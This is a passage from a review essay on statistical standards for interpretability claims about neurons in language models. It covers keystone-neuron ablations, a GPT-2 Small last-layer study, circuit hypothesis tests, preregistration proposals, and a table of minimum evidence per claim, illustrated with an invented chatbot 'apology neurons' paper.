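The largest ablation effects come from neurons that belong to no behavior in particular. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* looked for neurons that are highly active whatever the model is doing. It used four prompts, on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and arithmetic in another language, and kept the neurons that ranked near the top of their part of the network on all four. It then zeroed more and more of them, starting with the most active, until the model failed. (The paper counts the rows and columns of attention matrices as neurons too.)

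In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 90 such neurons were enough, or 0.007% of the total.

| Neurons set to zero | General knowledge | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| 90 keystone neurons | 0% | 0% |
| 90 random neurons | 70.6% | 48.6% |
| 90 random neurons of one type, for each of six types | 70.2% to 71.8% | 45.0% to 49.8% |

The six types are the up and down projections of the feed-forward block and four kinds of attention projection, so the location of the keystone neurons doesn't explain the collapse. The paper reports that zeroing neurons with unusually large weights, or a much larger number of random neurons, didn't reproduce the collapse either. Replacing each keystone neuron's activation with its average also brought every score to zero, so these neurons do more than supply a constant. Repeating the search with different prompts produced lists that overlapped by 97% for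 this model.

These controls don't account for activation size, which the search selected for. As with the massive activations discussed earlier, there may be no other neurons with activations of similar size to compare against.

"Collapse" also covers different kinds of failure. The general knowledge test is multiple choice, so a model that had forgotten everything but still picked an option would score about 25%. A score of zero means the model no longer gives usable answers. Llama also lost its ability to predict ordinary text, with perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rising from 12 to 522. In Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose only from 15.7 to 19.5, yet all the test scores fell to zero. It could still predict text fairly well, so it may have lost only the ability to finish an answer in the required form.

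These findings don't explain any single behavior. If the company's 20 apology neurons included a few keystone neurons, zeroing all 20 would stop the needless apologies only because it would break the chatbot.

### A readable layer in GPT-2 Small

Balogh's main claim is that 27 of the 3,072 neurons in GPT-2 Small's last feed-forward block form a readable program. Seven "consensus" neurons are active on most ordinary text. When few of them are active, an "exception" neuron tends to be strongly active, along with 19 others that adjust the prediction.

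The study has several of the safeguards that other neuron papers lack. Balogh corrected the significance tests for all 3,072 neurons, calculated error margins by resampling whole stretches of text instead of single tokens, and compared the trained model with one that had random weights. The exception neuron's firing rate varied with the number of active consensus neurons by 94 percentage points in the trained model and by less than two in the random one.

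The clearest finding is that the block helps when few of the seven consensus neurons are active. It raised the probability of the correct next token by an average of 0.187 when none were active and lowered it by 0.020 when all seven were. The effect changed sign between four and five active neurons, and the error margins excluded zero at every level. This supports the claim that the neurons detect when the block helps, but the model's confidence before the block might be an equally good and simpler detector. That confidence also rises with the number of active consensus neurons, and Balogh doesn't test whether the neurons add any information beyond it.

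Other parts of the program are less secure:

- **Corrected tests.** Only six of the named neurons were clearly more active when the exception neuron fired strongly, and one of the six was the exception neuron itself.
- **Neurons that fire together.** Five "core" neurons had overlaps of up to 0.998 in when they fire, compared with at most 0.53 in the random model. But two unrelated neurons that each fire on 99.9% of tokens would also overlap by 0.998, and two that fire on 69% would overlap by 0.53. The gap may partly reflect how often the neurons fire.
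- **Other layers.** Balogh reports that no other layer has this structure. The automatic search behind that comparison also missed the known structure in the last layer, where its best overlap was 0.12, so its failure elsewhere is not informative.

Balogh is careful about causation. Zeroing the exception neuron changed perplexity by less than 0.1%, and Balogh compares the neuron to a vote counter, whose removal doesn't change the election result. Zeroing all 20 neurons on the exception side raised perplexity by 2.1%. All the evidence comes from one small model and one source of text, Wikipedia articles. Balogh predicts that larger versions of GPT-2 have the same structure in their last layer, but hasn't tested this.

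### What the surviving claims have in common

The claims that held up best concern properties visible in the text, such as its language or whether a noun is plural. Researchers can label millions of tokens for these properties with few mistakes. But studies have used different definitions of a made-up answer and of what it means for a model to "know" a fact. That may be one reason claims about language neurons have held up better than claims about knowledge neurons or hallucination neurons.

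The better-supported causal claims also predict what should not change. Shifting French neurons should hurt the model's French but not its Japanese, and shifting other neurons by the same amount should hurt neither. Keystone neurons fail the first test by design.

The size of the set seems to matter less. A single neuron in BERT affected a whole family of plural words, while some languages in Llama-3.1-8B had several hundred neurons each. The evidence supports the claim that these language neurons contribute to a language, but it doesn't show that they are the complete set behind it. The keystone neurons come closest to being a unique set, since different prompts lead to nearly the same list, but they support almost everything the model does.

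## Which standards have been proposed, and would they work?

Most of the errors described so far have known remedies, but each researcher decides whether to apply them. Several groups have proposed standards that would make some of the remedies routine.

### Hypotheses that can fail

In their 2020 paper, which also covers the failed idea about class-selective units, Morcos and Leavitt ask researchers to state claims that an experiment could refute. They show how by improving one hypothesis in steps:

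1. **Very weak:** Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of how networks function. Nobody can test this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning.
2. **Weak:** If selectivity matters, networks should contain selective neurons. This is testable, but some selective neurons would exist by chance.
3. **Average:** If a network needs selectivity to be accurate, ablating single selective neurons should lower its accuracy.
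4. **Strong:** Ablating neurons selective for curves should lower accuracy on round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. If networks rely more on directions that mix several neurons, removing such a direction should do more damage.

The last version is much better, because it predicts the images on which performance will drop and includes a rival explanation. Morcos and Leavitt say it also separates necessity from sufficiency, but both of its experiments remove something, so they can test only necessity.

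This standard requires little more than some thought before the experiment. The company with the apologetic chatbot could predict that switching off its 20 neurons will cut needless apologies by at least five percentage points and warranted ones by less than one. Testing this prediction would expose general damage to the chatbot, but it wouldn't stop the researchers from using the test messages to choose the neurons.

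### Tests for circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, wrote statistical tests for three properties of an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit alone does the task as well as the full model, so on a random example each is about equally likely to do better.
- **Independence:** Once the circuit is gone, the performance of the remaining network is statistically unrelated to the full model's.
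- **Minimality:** Every connection matters. Removing one changes the score more than removing a connection from a randomly added path usually does.

They tested two circuits that programmers had built into small models and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
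| Naming the next variable in Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Completing sentences with the right name, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a circuit passes whenever the data don't reveal a flaw, and a small sample is less likely to reveal one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how often the first two tests miss a flaw.

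The GPT-2 circuits still have some value despite the failures. Both reproduced the model's behavior better than most random circuits, even when those contained 90% of the model's connections. They were just larger than necessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the year circuit, and a fifth from the name circuit, with little effect.

They also found that removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the whole model. This happened when they replaced the removed activations with ones from an altered prompt, but not when they used zeros. They conclude that damage alone is not enough to judge a circuit.

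A list of 20 neurons would fail the equivalence test because 20 neurons can't produce a reply on their own. The comparison with random sets of increasing size is easier to apply to neurons because it shows how many random neurons are needed to match the selected ones.

### A workflow for reporting

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a workflow for any kind of explanation. Applied to the apology neurons, it would ask the researchers to do the following:

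1. **State the target.** Define the behavior, the messages it covers, the kind of explanation allowed (say, a list of at most 20 neurons) and how to measure its error.
2. **Report the remaining error.** The best list of 20 neurons may still predict the chatbot's behavior badly.
3. **Check identifiability.** If several lists do equally well, report them all.
4. **Give the uncertainty.** Repeat the analysis on resampled messages and with other reasonable settings.
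5. **Test against nulls,** such as shuffled labels or a network with random weights.
6. **State the scope.** Specify whether the claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open.

Most of this workflow takes little computing, because bootstraps and many nulls reuse stored activations. Testing identifiability takes much more. Nobody can check every set of 20 neurons out of 300,000, so the company could show that its list is not unique by finding a rival, but it could hardly prove that no rival exists. The workflow also lets researchers choose a target that favors their explanation, as long as they report the choice.

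Lin and Liu propose a narrower standard that covers only causal claims. Researchers would state in the abstract whether the claim is causal and name the strategy that supports it. In the main text, they would list their assumptions, give a test or a possible refutation for each, and explain how the conclusions change if an assumption is false. This would take about a page of text.

Their audit of 30 papers gives the proposal limited support, because the coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details and couldn't have seen an assumptions section in the main text. Joshi and colleagues provide better evidence of a problem. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half of them as stronger than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable results.

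### Neuron readings as measurements

Wilam, whose study of Python constructs was discussed earlier, focuses on the prompts. People who write templates by hand fix details such as variable names and length without meaning to, while samples of real text leave those details uncontrolled. Wilam instead lists what can vary around a construct and samples each item at the rate it occurs in 253,398 public Python files.

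Because the list is explicit, Wilam can draw a second set of prompts from it and see how much the results change. For the "for" loop, the top 5% of neurons from the two draws overlapped by 87%, compared with 5% for two random selections of that size.

Nine checks follow, and two of them must pass before anyone interprets the neurons. The measured response must be larger than what the same analysis returns when the labels are shuffled, and larger than what it returns when comparing two halves of the same set of prompts. Wilam ran these two checks, which require far more storage, on only 31 of the 188 constructs, and all 31 passed easily.

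The remaining seven checks limit what researchers may claim, and they revealed problems. Changing the mix of prompts changed a typical result more than twice as much as drawing new prompts did. For the "for" loop, 49% of the neurons were sensitive to prompt length. The two draws also used the same eight basic code shapes for each construct, so their agreement overstates how repeatable the results are. Wilam therefore calculates error margins by resampling the shapes.

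The full study used 569,270 prompts and about two terabytes of stored activations, mostly because it followed the model through training. A study of one finished model could be much smaller, since a typical result had nearly settled after 56 of the 720 prompts in a set. The harder part would be listing everything that varies in customer messages, which have no formal grammar. Wilam has tried the method on only one model and one language.

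### Advice from the forums

Research forums are a source of simpler advice, such as the statistical suggestions for interpretability researchers that Bogdan posted on LessWrong in 2025. Three habits are especially useful for neuron studies:

- **Don't settle for p = 0.03.** If an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at p < 0.05, about three quarters of its significant results will have p < 0.01. Activations are cheap, so a borderline result is a reason to repeat the test on a larger, fresh sample.
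- **Check for outliers.** Neurons that occasionally spike can produce a high correlation from a handful of examples. A Spearman correlation, which replaces each value with its rank, is much less affected.
- **Distrust partial controls.** If a rough adjustment for message length halves an effect, a better adjustment might remove the rest.

### Preregistration

In psychology and medicine, researchers often preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before seeing the results. This separates the data that suggested an idea from the data that test it.

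Some interpretability researchers now also commit to predictions or tests in advance. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) set six predictions with numerical pass marks for each model before computing anything on the held-out data. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026) named results that would refute parts of its theory, and of the seven that applied, two occurred. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?* (2026) found the opposite of what it had predicted. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) canceled a planned causal stage because the model had failed a preliminary behavioral test.

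Preregistration is easy to cheat when an experiment takes minutes, because researchers can run it first and register it afterwards. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) would require researchers to disclose their pilot tests, including how many prompts and models they tried, but this still relies on them to report those tests honestly.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a better safeguard. Researchers register a study, then confirm it on the next released model that meets criteria they set in advance. Outsiders can't have examined that model before registration because it wasn't out yet. A list of neurons usually won't carry over to a new model, so a neuron study would have to register its search procedure instead, and the confirmation would test that procedure rather than the original list.

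The proposals catch different errors:

| Proposal | Main cost | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifiable hypotheses | Planning | Vague claims, general damage | Leaked data |
| Circuit tests | Running many random circuits | Unneeded parts, sets no better than random | Equally good rivals |
| Reporting workflow | Low, except for identifiability | Chance findings, results that training didn't produce | A target chosen to favor the result |
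| Stated assumptions | A page of text | Causal claims based on association | Flawed data |
| Calibrated profiles | Building and storing the prompt sets | Effects of wording and length, unstable lists | False localization claims |
| Preregistration | Less freedom to change the analysis | Uncounted comparisons, moved goalposts | A flawed plan |

### Have such reforms worked elsewhere?

The best evidence from psychology is indirect. Some journals offer registered reports, where they review the study plan and accept the paper before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

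Such a large gap suggests that registered reports reduce selective reporting. The gap doesn't measure how many findings are false, because researchers may use the format for riskier ideas or for replications of doubtful results. In 2024, a journal retracted a paper by Protzko and colleagues (2023) that had seemed to provide more direct evidence. The paper reported high replication rates for findings produced with preregistration and large samples, but it misdescribed what the researchers had preregistered, which was one reason for the retraction.

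Correcting for multiple comparisons did not solve brain imaging's statistical problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a 2016 study by Eklund and colleagues, which found that widely used statistical procedures inflated false positives. In 2020, Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues showed that different research groups could reach different results from the same scans and the same question. The case for reform therefore depends more on knowing how errors arise than on evidence of a measured drop in false findings.

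### Objections to the standards

Some researchers worry that formal standards would stifle exploration. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, an online collection of interpretability research, argues that a young field doesn't yet know which summary statistics to use, and that numbers can hide the complexity researchers want to study. That is a good reason not to demand p-values from exploratory work, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts from its workflow. But a paper that presents its discovery as an established fact should not be exempt. Researchers can explore on half of their data and test the resulting claim on the other half.

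Nanda and colleagues (2025) propose usefulness as the standard, judging interpretability by success on practical tasks that stand in for the final goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the practical task but fail at the final goal. Probes on sparse autoencoder features, for example, can fail when the data change. As with the interchangeable lists of apology neurons, usefulness may be enough for a detector, but it doesn't support a causal or localization claim.

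Thresholds are also somewhat arbitrary, including the 0.7 that Cavus and colleagues suggest for the overlap between repeated searches. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) defends numerical thresholds, arguing that they keep researchers from quietly weakening a claim that misses one. It says three of its most useful results came from its own thresholds, which made failures obvious.

A cutoff fixed in advance can still be a poor choice. It would be more informative to report the overlap alongside the overlap expected by chance and the overlap between two draws of the same kind of data. In Wilam's study, "for" in a loop and "for" in a comprehension (a compact way to build a list) shared about a quarter of their neurons. Chance would give 5%, and redrawing the loop prompts gave 87%. Under a cutoff of 0.7, this intermediate result would count only as a failure, even though the overlap was well above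 chance.

Better methods can sometimes do more than statistics. For example, shifting English neurons revealed effects that no significance test on the results of zeroing them would have found. But researchers need fair comparisons to know that a method is better. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many recent improvements, such as random baselines and limits on the power of probes, are statistical remedies.

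The most serious worry is that researchers will satisfy a checklist without understanding it. Vaddi and Vaddi shuffled labels and corrected for multiple tests when they re-tested hallucination neurons, which would have satisfied most checklists even though they ran few shuffles. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish real assumptions and tests from boilerplate.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, also warn of a "false sense of rigor". They propose a public platform where researchers could add replications, criticisms and negative results to a paper at any time, and develop guidelines from what they learn. In one of their examples, two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that weren't comparable. Continuous review could catch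 errors that no checklist covers, but only if enough people do the checking.

### The minimum evidence for each claim

The table combines these proposals with the tests from earlier sections. A paper that makes several claims needs the evidence in every matching row.

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| These neurons predict the behavior | A good score on new cases that played no part in choosing the neurons, compared with random sets and with simple cues such as length |
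| Training produced this signal | A better score than the same search gets in networks with random weights |
| This neuron detects X | High precision and recall at X's natural frequency, in several kinds of text, including counterexamples |
| The model uses this neuron to represent X | Evidence that it detects X, plus a change in the output that matches X when researchers copy in the neuron's value from another input |
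| Changing these neurons changes the behavior | An effect on new prompts that is larger than the effect of many control sets matched in layer and activation size |
| The effect is specific to this behavior | Evidence for the causal claim, plus little or no change in other abilities |
| These neurons, and not others, carry the behavior | All the evidence for a specific effect, a similar list from independent data, and worse results from near-duplicates and rival lists |

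The fourth row is based on *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026), which warns that researchers need matched interventions before they describe a component's role, even if the component affects the output and contains readable information about X.

Now consider an invented abstract for the company's paper:

> We identify 20 apology neurons in a customer-service chatbot. They predict needless apologies with an AUROC of 0.85. Switching them off cuts needless apologies from 40% to 31% (p < 0.001), while switching off 20 random neurons has no effect. The neurons detect customer anger and are where the chatbot computes whether to apologize.

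The AUROC means little unless readers know whether the test messages were used to choose the neurons, and what AUROC random neurons would get. The ablation result is more promising, but comparison with a single random set can't give a p-value below 0.5, and most of the neurons in that set may have been inactive anyway. The abstract also doesn't rule out that the ablation damaged the chatbot generally.

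The last sentence contains two further claims, both unsupported. To show that the neurons detect anger, the researchers would need to test them on calm complaints and on angry messages about other things. The claim about "the site" conflicts with the paper's results, since most needless apologies continued without the neurons.

Suppose the researchers then collect the missing evidence. A defensible abstract might read:

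> We selected 20 of a chatbot's 300,000 neurons using one set of messages. On messages from new customers, these neurons predict needless apologies with an AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.70 for random sets of neurons. Holding the 20 neurons at their average activation cuts needless apologies from 40% to 34%, a larger drop than we got with any of 200 control sets matched in layer and activation size. Warranted apologies are unchanged. A second search on new messages produced a list that worked equally well but shared only six neurons with the first, so other neurons can serve the same purpose.
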